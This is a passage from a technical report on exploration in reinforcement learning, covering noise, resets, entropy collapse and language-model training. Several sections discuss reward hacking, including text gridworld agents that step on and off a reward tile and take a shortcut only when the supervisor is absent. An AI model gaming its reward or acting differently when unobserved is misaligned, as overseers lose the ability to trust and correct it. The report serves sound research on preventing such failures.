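Bigger batches don't solve the problem, because the signal is weak even with exact averages. Take a softmax policy with two behaviours whose rewards differ by g, where the better one has a small probability p. Each update raises the logarithm of their probability ratio by about 2ηgp, so the better behaviour needs roughly 1/(2ηgp) updates to catch up. With η = 1 and g = 0.2:

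| Starting probability of the better behaviour | Updates until it reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 0.1% | about 2,500 |
| 0.0001% | about 2.5 million |

The same arithmetic lets a common action outgrow a better one early in training, but a settled policy has far more extreme probabilities.

### How long noise takes to push a policy out

Random errors in the updates can still carry a policy off its peak. Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search*, studied how long this takes. They model training as a steady uphill push plus random shocks:

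dθ = ∇J(θ) dt + ν dL,

where L is the random process that produces the shocks and ν sets their size.

Gaussian shocks are nearly all of similar size, so to leave a peak the policy needs a long run of them that mostly point downhill, while the gradient keeps pushing it back up. With heavy-tailed noise, most shocks are small but a few are enormous, and one of those can carry the policy off the peak in one jump. A draw from the Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, lands more than ten times its scale from the centre about 6% of the time, whereas a Gaussian draw lands more than ten standard deviations from the centre about once in 10²³ draws.

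The tail index α describes how rare the big jumps are. Below α = 2, the chance of a jump larger than x falls roughly as 1/x^α. The Cauchy distribution has α = 1, and α = 2 gives the Gaussian, whose tail falls much faster. In one dimension and for small noise, the average time to leave a peak grows as

- exp(2H/ν²) with Gaussian noise
- (α/2)(a/ν)^α with heavy-tailed noise

Here H is the height of the barrier, meaning how far the average reward drops between the peak and the lowest point the policy has to cross, and a is the distance from the peak to the edge. The height matters only for Gaussian noise, because a single large jump skips the low ground. With ν = 0.1, α = 1.5 and constant factors ignored:

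| Peak | H | a | Exit time, Gaussian | Exit time, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and narrow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 490 million | 8 |
| Low and broad | 0.05 | 5 | 22,000 | 265 |
| Tall and broad | 0.1 | 5 | 490 million | 265 |

Halving the noise multiplies the escape times under heavy-tailed noise by 2.8, but it raises the time to escape over the low hill under Gaussian noise from 22,000 to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

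Suppose the exploit is the tall, narrow peak, the intended behaviour is the low, broad hill, and each exit from one leads to the other. The policy then spends nearly all of its time on the exploit with Gaussian noise, but only about 8/(8 + 265), or 3%, with heavy-tailed noise. If the exploit is broad and the intended behaviour is narrow, heavy-tailed noise drives the policy off the intended behaviour and leaves it on the exploit.

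### Heavy tails in practice

These results depend on strong assumptions. Bedi and colleagues assume a finite number of separate peaks, a gradient that points inwards around each one, and independent shocks with a fixed tail index. Their theorems also require α to be above 1, which excludes the Cauchy policy they used in their main experiments.

The shocks come from the policy gradient, so the designer can't set them directly. Bedi and colleagues make the shocks heavier-tailed by drawing actions from a heavy-tailed distribution. On a small test problem called 1D Mario, they estimated a tail index of about 0.2 for the gradients of the Cauchy policy and about 1 for those of the Gaussian policy. Gaussian shocks would have an index of 2, so both policies produced heavy-tailed shocks, with heavier tails under the Cauchy policy.

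Bedi and colleagues assume bounded rewards and note that the gradient of the Cauchy policy's log-probability is also bounded. With discounting, these bounds limit the whole gradient estimate, so the shocks can't follow a power law at every size. The escape formula can then hold only approximately, and only for peaks narrow enough for the largest possible jump to clear.

The main experiment uses a variant of mountain car, a standard task in which a car moves between two hills. A decoy at position 2.667 gives a reward of 10, a goal at position −4 gives 500, and each step subtracts the square of the action from the reward. Episodes start at 2.26, close to the decoy. With the scale of both policies fixed at 3, the Gaussian policy settled on the decoy, while the Cauchy policy learned to reach the far goal.

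The experiment supports heavy-tailed policies as a way to escape a decoy, but it doesn't show why they work. A Cauchy policy takes larger actions, so the car may have escaped because it reached the far goal more often while collecting data, not because the policy jumped between peaks in parameter space. The escape was also useful only because the designer wanted the car to earn the 500 points.

Heavy tails also slow ordinary learning. In the bound Bedi and colleagues prove, reaching a gradient accuracy of ζ takes about 1/ζ² updates for a Gaussian policy and at least 1/ζ³ for a heavy-tailed policy with α = 1.5. For ζ = 0.1, that is 100 updates versus 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

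### Raising the noise or going back to a checkpoint

The simplest intervention is to increase the exploration noise again. Doubling the temperature of a softmax policy halves the differences between its scores, so an action that was a million times less likely than the preferred one becomes a thousand times less likely. The policy then samples that action far more often, but it also samples every other rare action more often, including useless ones, so reward falls while the temperature is high.

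Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, tested a similar idea on simulated robots. They compared several schedules for the weight of PPO's entropy bonus, including a cosine schedule with warm restarts, which periodically returns the weight to a high value. The best schedule was a cosine decay without restarts, but the best constant weight beat it. Yan and colleagues suggest that frequent changes to the weight make the agent's objective a moving target. The restarts came at set times, whether or not the policy was stuck, so the result doesn't rule out that a single well-timed increase could help.

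The alternative is to reload a checkpoint from before the policy settled. If the better behaviour had a probability of 5% then and has 0.0001% now, going back saves millions of updates in the two-behaviour example. However, the policy loses everything else it has learned since, and the run may settle in the same place again. A new random seed can help only if the first outcome was partly luck. Otherwise, the designer has to change the reward, the data or the noise.

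### Coverage collapse and reference resets

A policy can lose a good behaviour even while its average reward is rising. Suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1.0, with probability 1/6, gives a decent answer, worth 0.9, with probability 1/2, and spreads the remaining 1/3 over many answers worth 0. The average reward is 0.617. After one exact policy gradient update with η = 1, the average reward rises to 0.640 and the decent answer's probability rises from 50% to 53.0%, but the best answer's probability falls from 16.7% to 16.3%. The best answer's logit increased, but the decent answer's logit increased more because the policy already gave that answer more often.

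The loss in this example is small and temporary. Huang and colleagues constructed a problem where the loss becomes enormous, and they call this coverage collapse. They measure coverage by the average number of answers a model must generate to produce a best one, so lower is better. Their starting model needs at most six answers. To get within δ of the highest reward, plain policy gradient first passes through a policy that needs about exp(1/√δ) answers, up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, this is 22,000 answers for δ = 0.01 and 490 million for δ = 0.0025. The number of updates grows at least in proportion to the number of answers. Neither sampling error nor shared parameters can be the cause, because the gradients are exact and each answer has its own score.

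A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent the collapse. A strong penalty keeps the policy from getting within δ of the best reward. A penalty weak enough to allow that starts to pull the policy back only after the best answer has become extremely rare.

Reference resets avoid this trade-off by using a strong penalty and moving the reference. Training solves an easy problem close to the current reference, makes the result the new reference and repeats. If it solves each problem exactly, a round changes the policy to

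new π(a) ∝ π(a) exp(κ r(a)),

where κ is larger when the penalty is weaker. This is the natural policy gradient update without an entropy bonus. Each round multiplies the ratio between two answers by the same factor, however rare the better one is. With κ = 1 and a reward gap of 0.2, an answer that starts a million times less likely than its rival catches up after log(10⁶)/0.2, or 69 rounds. Ordinary gradient ascent needed 2.5 million updates.

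A round takes much more work than an update because the policy has to sample the rare answer before it can learn from it. Huang and colleagues proved that if every round is accurate enough, the policy keeps producing best answers at least half as often as the original model on most prompts. But the number of samples this guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of answers the original model needs to produce a best one. Resets are therefore a good way to preserve a behaviour that the model still shows, but they need many samples to recover one that it has nearly lost. A designer whose policy has already collapsed should first go back to an earlier checkpoint.

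The full guarantees cover policies with a fixed set of features and a reward that is linear in those features, which is much simpler than training a whole language model. Huang and colleagues also offer some practical support, citing a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that the penalty keeping a policy near a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow training, and that periodic resets counteract this.

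Resetting the reference policy also removes a limit on reward hacking. Suppose an exploit starts a thousand times less likely than honest work and earns 0.2 more reward, with κ = 10. With a fixed reference, the best policy raises the exploit's relative probability by a factor of e² = 7.4, so its probability stays below 1%. After five resets the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the exploit's probability is about 96%. The resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested led to flatter regions, but the exact update does not favour flat optima over sharp ones.

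### Adding noise to the rewards

If identical rewards are the problem, a designer can add noise to make them differ. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add zero-mean Gaussian noise to every reward and reduce it linearly. Reducing the noise to zero over the first 30% of training worked well on all their tasks. The noise pulls the policy in random directions, so the agent tries more varied behaviour. They proved that, to a first approximation, one update with noisy targets makes a network's outputs more varied without changing their average.

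SAC learns from stored experience, and the agent stores each noise draw with its step. Until the noise fades, a step with a lucky draw looks better than it was every time the agent replays it, which gives the agent a reason to return there. Fresh noise on every replay would average out.

Ma and colleagues did not test GRPO, but a small calculation shows how it would respond to reward noise. Suppose noise changes four equal rewards to 1.01, 0.99, 1.02 and 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.0158, so the advantages are 0.63, −0.63, 1.26 and −1.26. Noise a hundred times larger would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all four answers are identical, these advantages multiply the same gradient and cancel out. The noise can only shift probability at random among behaviours that the policy still samples.

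Ma and colleagues tested nine robot tasks, each with sparse and dense rewards, over five random seeds. Some of the gains were very large:

| Task and reward | SAC | SAC with reward noise | PPO | PPO with reward noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a block by hand, sparse | 0.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 60.3 |
| Picking up an object, dense | 0.07 | 19.0 | 0.07 | 21.9 |
| Ant running, dense | 442 | 638 | 187 | 713 |

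In a mountain-car task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty for every push, so an agent that hasn't found the goal does best by sitting still. SAC learned to sit still, while SAC with reward noise found the goal.

The noise was present from the start in all of these runs, so they are evidence that it keeps a policy from settling too early, but they don't show that it frees a policy that has already settled. The method adds almost no computation, but it often learned more slowly than methods that reward new situations directly, and Ma and colleagues say that it works poorly when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks extremely long.

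### Scoring the best of several tries

Retry objectives score a policy by the best of M sampled actions instead of the average one. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, showed that this can widen a policy without an entropy bonus. If the reward slopes upwards in some direction, a wider policy has a better chance that at least one of its tries lands higher up. For a Gaussian policy with a small standard deviation σ, the expected gain is about

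σ × (slope of the reward) × (average maximum of M standard Gaussian draws).

The last factor is 0 for M = 1 and 1.03 for M = 4. With M = 4 and a slope of 2, the objective therefore rises by about 2.06 for each unit increase in σ, so training widens the policy.

Near the best action, the objective narrows the policy again, but slowly. If the reward is −a² and the policy is centred on the best action, a = 0, the pull towards a smaller σ is 2σ for a single try and about 0.24σ for four, since one of the four is usually close to the centre. The policy still ends at the best action with no noise, so there is no bonus to phase out.

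However, the objective widens the policy only where the reward has a slope, and the slope at a smooth local optimum is zero. Training further narrows a policy that has narrowed onto a poor peak, just as it would on the best peak. The objective can help only if the policy is still wide enough for some tries to reach a region of higher reward. It would then magnify rare successes, including exploits. An exploit that scores highest and has a 5% chance on each try appears in 19% of sets of four tries.

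On six simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, Nishimori and Parmas found returns comparable to SAC's. Policies trained with more tries generally had higher entropy, but late in training on HalfCheetah, entropy was lower with eight tries than with two or four. They suspect Adam caused this drop, because this standard optimiser rescales small gradients and so cancels some of the slowdown near the optimum. The method adds computation because it has to rate 8 or 16 sampled actions per situation. They present the experiments as a proof of concept.

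### Keeping the noise until the goal is reached

Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation (GAGE), the method of Yan and colleagues, ties the noise to how well the agent is doing. It measures goal achievement g as the current goal reward divided by the highest possible one, and keeps the standard deviation of the actions at or above

σ₀(1 − g).

With σ₀ = 0.5, an agent that has reached 20% of the goal must keep a standard deviation of at least 0.4, and one that has reached 90% may reduce it to 0.05. When actions are discrete, GAGE instead limits the range of their scores. If no two scores can differ by more than 3, each of 11 actions keeps a probability of at least 0.5%. This prevents the million-fold imbalances that make a settled policy hard to change.

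Yan and colleagues designed five tasks with dense rewards and strong local optima, such as making a robot dog cross a balance beam. Standard PPO quickly reduced its noise to collect easy rewards for staying upright or saving energy. The dog learned to stand still on the beam, and tuning the entropy bonus did not noticeably help. With σ₀ = 0.5, GAGE solved all five tasks. On 12 simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, adding GAGE to SAC gave similar final returns on most tasks and better returns on three.

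Random Network Distillation, which rewards novelty, slowed the loss of noise but did not solve the five tasks. Yan and colleagues suspect that most new situations for a walking robot are falls, which suggests that some kinds of exploration are less useful than others.

GAGE needs a sensible target return, which the designer has to guess when the maximum is unknown. Yan and colleagues tried guesses from 0.1 to 10 times the return of the best tuned PPO agent. At 0.1 and 0.25 times, the noise disappeared too early and the agent failed on four of the five tasks. At 10 times, the agent always appeared far from its target, so it kept too much noise and did worse.

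The choice of what g measures matters most for reward hacking. In one version of a tightrope task, three of five PPO runs learned to stand still and save energy, which earned high returns with little progress towards the goal. If g came from the total return, the noise floor would fall just as the agent perfected that behaviour. Yan and colleagues recommend measuring only the rewards tied to the goal, so the floor stays high. Even then, g controls only the noise, while the updates still follow the full training reward. If that reward favours standing still, the agent still learns to do so, but with noisier actions. Yan and colleagues distinguish their problem from reward hacking because an agent stuck on a poor solution typically isn't maximising its reward, while a reward-hacking agent is.

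### Repairing the reward before moving the policy

None of these interventions favours the intended behaviour when the proxy scores the exploit higher. Heavy-tailed noise favours broad peaks, reward noise favours neither behaviour, and resets and retries favour whatever scores highest. Suppose the exploit earns 1.0 and the intended behaviour 0.8, and a designer moves a settled policy to an even mix of the two. In the two-behaviour example with η = 1, ordinary training would bring the exploit back to 95% in about 60 updates.

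Repairing the reward isn't enough either. If the designer lowers the exploit's reward to 0.3 but the intended behaviour has a probability of only 0.01%, that behaviour needs about 10,000 updates to reach 50%. From a checkpoint where its probability was still 5%, it would need about 25 updates. If no such checkpoint exists, fine-tuning on examples of the intended behaviour can also raise its starting probability. Before restarting, the designer should score both behaviours again under the repaired reward, along with any variants of the exploit that the repair might have missed.

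## Exploration in language-model training

Most of the agents discussed so far started with no useful behaviour, so exploration noise strongly influenced what they learned first. A language model already writes coherent answers when reinforcement learning begins, and it explores mainly by sampling from its own output distribution. Each action is a single token, so a strategy for a proof, a program or a series of web searches can span thousands of actions.

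### Many tokens, few strategies

Random sampling varies the wording of an answer far more often than the approach. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report that fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary have a probability above one in a million at a typical position. Many of those few lead to the same approach. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that some tokens, such as those with high entropy, mark real decisions, while others follow from them. They also point out that a limited number of samples will almost never include a very unlikely sequence, even though its probability is never exactly zero.

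Suppose a different strategy begins with one unusual choice that the model makes 1% of the time, and the rest follows naturally. About 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain that strategy. If the strategy requires three such choices at separate points, its probability falls to one in a million, and only about one group in 62,500 will contain it.

Raising the sampling temperature is a crude remedy because it also makes useless tokens more likely. At a given position, the preferred token might have a probability of about 99%, an alternative 1%, and each of the other 152,000 tokens one in a billion. Doubling the temperature replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales them all to sum to one. The alternative becomes ten times as likely relative to the preferred token, but the 152,000 useless tokens together get about 80% of the probability. An Atari agent has at most 18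 actions, so it has no comparable tail of useless actions.

### Gridworlds as text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested exploration in language models directly by converting the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues to text. The model is shown the grid drawn in characters, which symbol marks its position, and the four possible moves. The prompt doesn't mention the goal, the rewards or any danger. At each of up to 50 steps, the model writes out its reasoning and then chooses a move.

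The experiments used GRPO, with groups of four episodes, to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The 7B model was trained with three random seeds on each gridworld. The 14B runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor were too expensive to finish, so their results come from runs that had passed 100 steps but had not converged.

| Gridworld | Model | Proxy reward | True reward |
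|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7B and 14B | about 22 | near 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7B, two of three seeds | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | about 40 | about 25 |
| Island Navigation | 14B, best seed | about 45 | the same |

In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step on and off one arrow tile. In Absent Supervisor, the 1.5B and 3B models ended with a true reward near zero, well below their proxy reward. In Island Navigation, models up to 7B and some 14B runs learned to walk into the water. Training worked well only on a fourth gridworld, Distributional Shift, where the agent has to get past lava.

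Çağatan and Zhao then tried several remedies:

- An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 left the exploits as they were. A weight of 0.1 made the output incoherent and the reward strongly negative.
- A prompt that asked the model to consider unvisited areas and to question the obvious move produced more varied behaviour at first. The model still ended up taking the shortcut in Absent Supervisor.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference there either.
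- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same position in different episodes, gave the same results as GRPO on Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.

They conclude that the underlying cause is an exploration failure. In their account, the model can read the grid and go for the nearest reward, so it settles on that behaviour before it discovers the safe one.

### Were these exploration failures?

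If the trained models were stuck in a local optimum of the proxy reward, a model that explored more would find a behaviour that earned more of it. Boat Race has no such behaviour. Laps and stepping back and forth both earn 0.5 per step, or at most 25 in a 50-step episode. (The paper lists a maximum of about 50, which fits the original 100-step episodes.) In the experiments, an untrained and much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps and averaged 24.07 in proxy reward and 48.42 in true reward. The trained models earned about 22 in proxy reward by stepping back and forth, and two wasted moves per episode would account for the difference.

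Sampling some laps might still have helped by luck. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group with returns of 22, 22, 22 and 24, the 24 gets an advantage of 1.73, and it would get the same advantage if it were higher by a smaller margin. A run that sampled clean laps while its exploit was still clumsy could therefore have shifted towards laps. Once the model performs the exploit without mistakes, laps no longer earn a higher return. Finer credit assignment wouldn't help either, since the two behaviours earn the same rewards step by step.

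In Absent Supervisor, the policy with the highest proxy reward takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. The 14B model seems to have been moving toward that policy. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a true reward of at most 17, and this model reached about 25, so it must have taken the safe detour in some episodes. If the text version keeps the original rewards and supervises half the episodes, both of the model's scores are consistent with taking the detour in about two thirds of supervised episodes and almost no unsupervised ones. More exploration would probably have made it better at distinguishing supervised episodes from unsupervised ones.

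In Island Navigation, by contrast, drowning is a poor local optimum. If one episode in a group ends quickly in the water and the others wander until time runs out, GRPO reinforces the drowning. A model that reaches the goal earns about 45, and one 14B seed learned to do so. Çağatan and Zhao hesitate to credit scale for this result, because the other seeds did not match it.

The evidence against the entropy bonus as a search tool therefore comes mostly from Island Navigation, the one gridworld here where better search would have raised the reward and the bonus still didn't help. This evidence is limited because there was only one usable bonus weight, there were few seeds, and no curves were published. The models also appeared to mistake the water for the goal, perhaps because both end the episode, and varying the tokens does little to correct that mistake.

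The scores before training do not fit well with the idea that competence caused the failures. In Absent Supervisor, the 1.5B model scored exactly −50 in all 50 test episodes, which is the return for wandering until time runs out. In Island Navigation, the 14B model averaged −2.1, so it was already walking into the water almost at once. The models' initial behavior clearly mattered, but in these cases that behavior was mistaken, not skilled.

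Stating the task in the prompt had a larger effect than any of the noise settings. When the prompt asked Qwen3-235B-Instruct, another untrained model, to complete laps, the model's true reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. Çağatan and Zhao didn't try such a prompt during training. It could make laps common in the first samples, which matters most when two behaviours earn the same reward.

### Why entropy falls during training

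GRPO tends to make a language model less random as training goes on, which *DAPO* calls entropy collapse. In the paper's first experiments, entropy dropped quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical, which left the model little to learn from.

A covariance explains the direction of the change. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, credit Cui and colleagues with making this connection in 2025. For a small update that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × advantage) and rescales,

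change in entropy ≈ −η × covariance(log π, advantage).

Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If only the common answer earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 0.1, the rare answer's advantage is −0.9, and entropy falls by 0.198η. If only the rare answer earns the reward, entropy rises by the same amount. A competent model mostly succeeds with answers it already favours, so its entropy usually falls. A rare exploit would raise entropy at first as it becomes more common, and someone watching only the entropy curve could mistake the increase for healthy exploration.

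Some of the fall is unavoidable. Jiang and colleagues consider a set of answers that the model can realistically produce, of which K earn full reward and M earn nothing. If the model succeeds with probability C, its entropy is at most

H(C) + C log K + (1 − C) log M,

where H(C) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability C. With 10 successful answers out of 1,000, the limit is 6.9 for a model that picks at random, 5.3 for one that succeeds half the time and 2.4 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. If only one answer succeeds, the last figure drops to 0.13. A target that keeps entropy high throughout training may therefore conflict with solving the task.

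Low entropy doesn't reliably mean poor results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, but the 7B model solved 71.0% of the maths problems in MATH500 when it always chose its most probable token. Other methods kept more entropy without consistently scoring higher.

### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

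*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five attempts to train a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by querying a search engine over several turns.

| Version | Method | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No entropy control | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| 2 and 3 | Fixed entropy bonus | Collapsed with a small weight, exploded with a large one |
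| 4 | Higher upper clipping limit | Collapsed later |
| 5 | Clip-Cov, with the higher limit | Eased from about 0.73 towards 0.64 by step 750 |

With a large weight, the model was rewarded for being uncertain and began to write noise, in effect exploiting the bonus. Verma argues that no constant weight can work for a whole run, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. A weight that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. These results come from one developer's runs on one agent. Verma's chart of the five versions interpolates between a few logged values, so it is better evidence of where each run ended than of the path it took.

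Hu and colleagues give a more general reason, based on vocabulary size and answer length. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, so in a vocabulary of V tokens, at least V − 1/δ have a probability below δ. The gradient of the entropy includes a factor of size |1 + log π(a)| for every token a, and this factor grows as the token becomes rarer. With V = 152,064 and δ = 0.0001, at least 142,064 tokens have a factor above 8.2, and the sizes of these factors add up to more than a million at every position in the answer.

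That total overstates the bonus's actual effect on rare tokens. In a softmax policy, the bonus changes a token's score in proportion to its probability, so each rare token's score changes very little. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out how parameters affect probabilities. But even a small shift of probability to rare tokens is enough to do damage. If 0.01% of the probability at each position goes to useless tokens, a 100-token answer avoids all of them 99% of the time, while an 8,000-token answer does so only 45% of the time. In a long derivation, everything after a stray token builds on it. The same shift adds only about 0.002 to the entropy at each position, which would be hard to notice in a training log.

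The vocabulary size may also roughly explain why Çağatan and Zhao's two weights had such different effects. The entropy at one position can be at most log 152,064, or 11.9. If the bonus is an average over tokens, it can reach at most 0.12 at a weight of 0.01 and 1.2 at a weight of 0.1. GRPO's advantages lie between −1.73 and 1.73 in groups of four, so the bonus can be comparable in size to the reward only at the higher weight. Hu and colleagues saw a model degrade towards the uniform distribution at an intermediate weight of 0.05.

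### Clipping and adaptive control

A designer can change the parts of the update that reduce entropy instead of rewarding entropy directly. PPO and GRPO limit how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. *DAPO* points out that with the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to certainty. The paper's Clip-Higher method raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%. If every round pushed a token to its upper limit, going from 1% to 50% would take 16 rounds instead of 22.

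*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by making the rewards random. It proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower one raises it. In experiments on maths tasks, tuning the two limits was enough to control entropy and prevent its collapse.

In *DAPO*, adding Clip-Higher raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition only from 36% to 38%. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from dynamic sampling, which discards prompts where every answer is right or every answer is wrong and samples others until the batch is full. This saves effort on solved problems. However, if a model always passes a task by using the same exploit, dynamic sampling would discard that task too, and training would not correct the exploit.

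Clip-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, calculates each token's contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, then cancels the gradient for a small share of the tokens whose contribution is high. These are mostly tokens that the model already favours and that training is about to reinforce further. Verma's fifth version applied this to about 2 in every 10,000 tokens. Between steps 500 and 750, entropy continued to fall slowly while accuracy on two question-answering tests rose by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points.

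The method is less dependable than Verma's run suggests. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every answer then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Hu and colleagues also found that Clip-Cov averaged 39.3% over five maths benchmarks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.2% for plain GRPO.

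Two other methods adjust the amount of control as training goes on:

- *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests an adaptive bonus whose weight changes to keep entropy above a threshold. The threshold is the model's own entropy before training, 0.3657 on 1,000 sampled prompts.
- *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a KL penalty, and makes it strongest for tokens that have low entropy and high covariance.

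Neither method takes account of what the extra variety consists of, which matters a great deal if some of the rewarded answers are exploits.

### Tying exploration to success

Jin and colleagues separate the entropy of a model's answers into three parts. If the model succeeds with probability p, then

total entropy = H(p) + p × (entropy among successes) + (1 − p) × (entropy among failures).

They give the example of a model that succeeds half the time and has two ways to succeed and two ways to fail. It could use its two successful answers 49% and 1% of the time and each failure 25% of the time, or it could use each successful answer 25% of the time and the two failures 49% and 1% of the time. Total entropy is the same in both cases, so an ordinary entropy bonus rewards them equally, but only the second model regularly uses both successful answers. In their experiments, GRPO with such a bonus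 kept entropy high but often failed to find a correct answer over repeated attempts.

The ExPPO method multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on how surprising the answer is compared with the rest of its group. It gives more credit for rare successes than for common ones, and smaller penalties for rare failures. When the model usually fails, the method mainly adjusts the advantages of rare answers. When the model usually succeeds, the method mainly reduces the credit for common successes.

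Suppose 12 of 16 answers succeed, so each success starts with an advantage of 0.58. At full strength, the adjustment raises the advantage of a fairly rare success (0.8 on a surprise scale from −1 to 1) to 0.69 and lowers that of a fairly common one (−0.5) to 0.36. A final rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. At the end of training, ExPPO found a correct answer within a few tries more often than GRPO did, with or without the bonus, on all three models and on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task.

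All of this assumes that the reward identifies successes correctly. If the 12 successes were 11 legitimate solutions and one rare exploit that the checker wrongly accepted, the exploit would get the extra credit. Exploration tied to success makes sense when the checker is sound, but with a flawed checker it could make the model learn an exploit sooner. Jin and colleagues measured correctness and diversity, so their results don't show how often that would happen.

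### Varying whole answers

Another approach puts the randomness into the prompt. Hu and colleagues sample answers in groups of 16, half from the ordinary prompt and half from the same prompt with an added sentence telling the model to choose a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10. Training rewards low entropy once the seed is known and, more weakly, high entropy without a seed. The model can therefore be confident within each answer while different seeds lead to different lines of reasoning. This resembles parameter noise, where one random draw also lasts for a whole episode. After training, the model runs on the ordinary prompt, without seeds.

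The method raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from plain GRPO's 45.0% to 49.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. Two other models gained about 3 points each. The method looks promising for finding more correct solutions, but no evidence yet shows whether it leads a model towards or away from exploits.

If the model never samples the intended behaviour, varying its answers may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues bring in a stronger model at the important decisions. They mix the two models' next-token probabilities and give the stronger model more weight where the model in training is uncertain:

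mixed policy = (1 − w) × trained model + w × stronger model,

where w rises with the entropy at that position, up to 1. An answer written with this help affects training only if it earns more than the average unaided answer, and the influence of such answers fades over time. Jiang and colleagues report better results on six maths benchmarks and less entropy collapse. Like fine-tuning on examples, this makes useful behaviour common enough to reinforce. The reward still decides which guided answers count, so an exploit suggested by the stronger model would pass too.

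### When forced exploration helped

In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to rewrite search queries. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The model was stuck on a behaviour that earned less reward than the intended one.

The easiest policy was to copy the user's query unchanged. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents to answer, the original queries scored 0.663, while the untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.637. On average, rewriting therefore scored worse than copying until the model got better at it. An earlier prompt had further encouraged copying by telling the model to keep the query if it couldn't improve it.

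Wang and colleagues replaced that instruction with one that encouraged the model to try different rewriting strategies. In some runs they also subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model copied the query. The ablation on HotpotQA separates the two changes:

| Training condition | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
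| The same prompt, with a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The whole improvement comes from the new prompt. It worked here because good rewrites get more reward than copies, whereas the exploration prompt in Absent Supervisor led the model to a shortcut that gets more reward than the safe route. But the model also needs its prompt at test time, so part of the gain may come from better instructions rather than better exploration during training.

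With the penalty, the model rewrote almost every query and its score fell by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The penalty also changed the reward. If copying a query scores 0.70 and the best rewrite scores 0.69, a penalty of 0.02 for copying gives the rewrite the higher reward. Wang and colleagues suggest this explains the lower score, since some queries are already optimal.

They call copying the query a form of reward hacking. By this report's definition, it is closer to an ordinary local optimum, because a copied query that retrieves the right documents still gives the user what they wanted, and better rewrites earn more reward.

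A penalty also can't start exploration on its own. If all the answers in a group copy the query, they all lose the same 0.02 and every advantage is still zero. The penalty has an effect only if at least one answer in the group is a rewrite, and in this experiment the prompt had already made rewrites common.

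## How noisy exploration fails

Random exploration that isn't guided by pretraining can fail even when the reward is correct and the amount of noise looks reasonable. The random actions may cancel each other out, or break something before the agent has learned to avoid it. Replacing them with a reward for novelty can give the agent a new way to exploit its reward.

### Moves that cancel out

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a chain of N states and moves left or right by a coin flip at each step. If it has only N − 1 steps, the minimum needed to reach the right end, every flip must send it right, which has a probability of 1/2^(N−1). With no time limit, it reaches the right end after N(N − 1) steps on average, assuming a left move at the left end leaves it in place.

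| States | Chance of crossing in the fewest possible steps | Average steps with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 90 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 380 |
| 50 | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2,450 |

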